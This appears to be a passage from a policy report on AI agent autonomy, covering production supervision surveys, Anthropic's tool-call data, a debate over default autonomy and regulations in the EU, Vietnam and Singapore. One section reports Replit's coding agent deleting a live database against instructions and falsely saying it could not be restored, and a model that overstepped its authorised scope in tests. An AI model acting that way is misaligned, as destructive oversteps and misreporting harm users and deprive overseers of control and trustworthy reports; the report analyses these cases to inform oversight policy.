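Organisations that use agents mostly supervise them closely. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely on people to check its work.

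Teams also limit the damage an agent can do. One agent investigates faults and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Other agents make changes in a test environment, where software checks them before release. Just over half of the systems serve the organisation's own employees, partly because mistakes do less harm there and experts are nearby. Some teams have a model rate its confidence in each answer. They send the low-confidence answers to experts and check a random sample of the rest.

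Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, mainly through their professional networks, and they advise against reading the figures as estimates of how common each practice is. The models have also improved since then.

Anthropic has a larger but less detailed set of data, from nearly a million tool calls on its public interface that it had a model classify. About 80% came from agents with some safeguard, such as limited permissions, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

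### How much autonomy should be the default?

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. Anthropic's employees needed to intervene less as the agent got better at their hardest tasks.

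*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) argues instead that organisations limit their agents because current models aren't reliable enough to work alone for long. Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy supports this. The tight limits on agents reported in the production survey are weaker support, since a team may also limit an agent because it has no good way to test it.

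The two sides partly measure different things. Anthropic acknowledges that METR's figure isn't directly comparable with how long an agent runs. An agent that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks may be very useful to someone who checks the results, but few operators would let it act alone. The overhang is most plausible for work that is easy to check and reverse, such as searching and drafting. For irreversible actions, nobody can gather enough error-free runs to show that the agent is reliable, so the default should be to require human approval.

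### Replit's deleted database and GPT-6.1 Astra

The Replit case shows why permission to delete needs its own decision. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it not to change anything. The agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. A long record of good code would have been very little evidence about this risk. Afterwards, Replit's chief executive said that the company would separate development databases from live ones so that an agent working on the code couldn't reach live data, which removes the danger more reliably than another instruction.

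In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal. An operator would probably have missed this problem in 40 runs, because ordinary requests give an agent few reasons to overstep. The policy team should therefore read what a developer publishes about whether its model respects limits. It should also treat any overstep as grounds for resuming supervision, even if no harm followed.

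### What the law asks of operators

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An agent that writes research briefs would probably not count as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, override their output and stop them.

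Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the systems work, and keep the systems' logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that a system poses a risk, they must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend its use. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

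Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. Tuan and Sanyal report that it classifies AI in banking and insurance as high-risk and requires compliance by September 2027.

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations assess an agent's risks and limit its access before deployment, make named people accountable, and require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. It also recommends regular checks that human oversight still works. The policy team's planted faults would be one such check.
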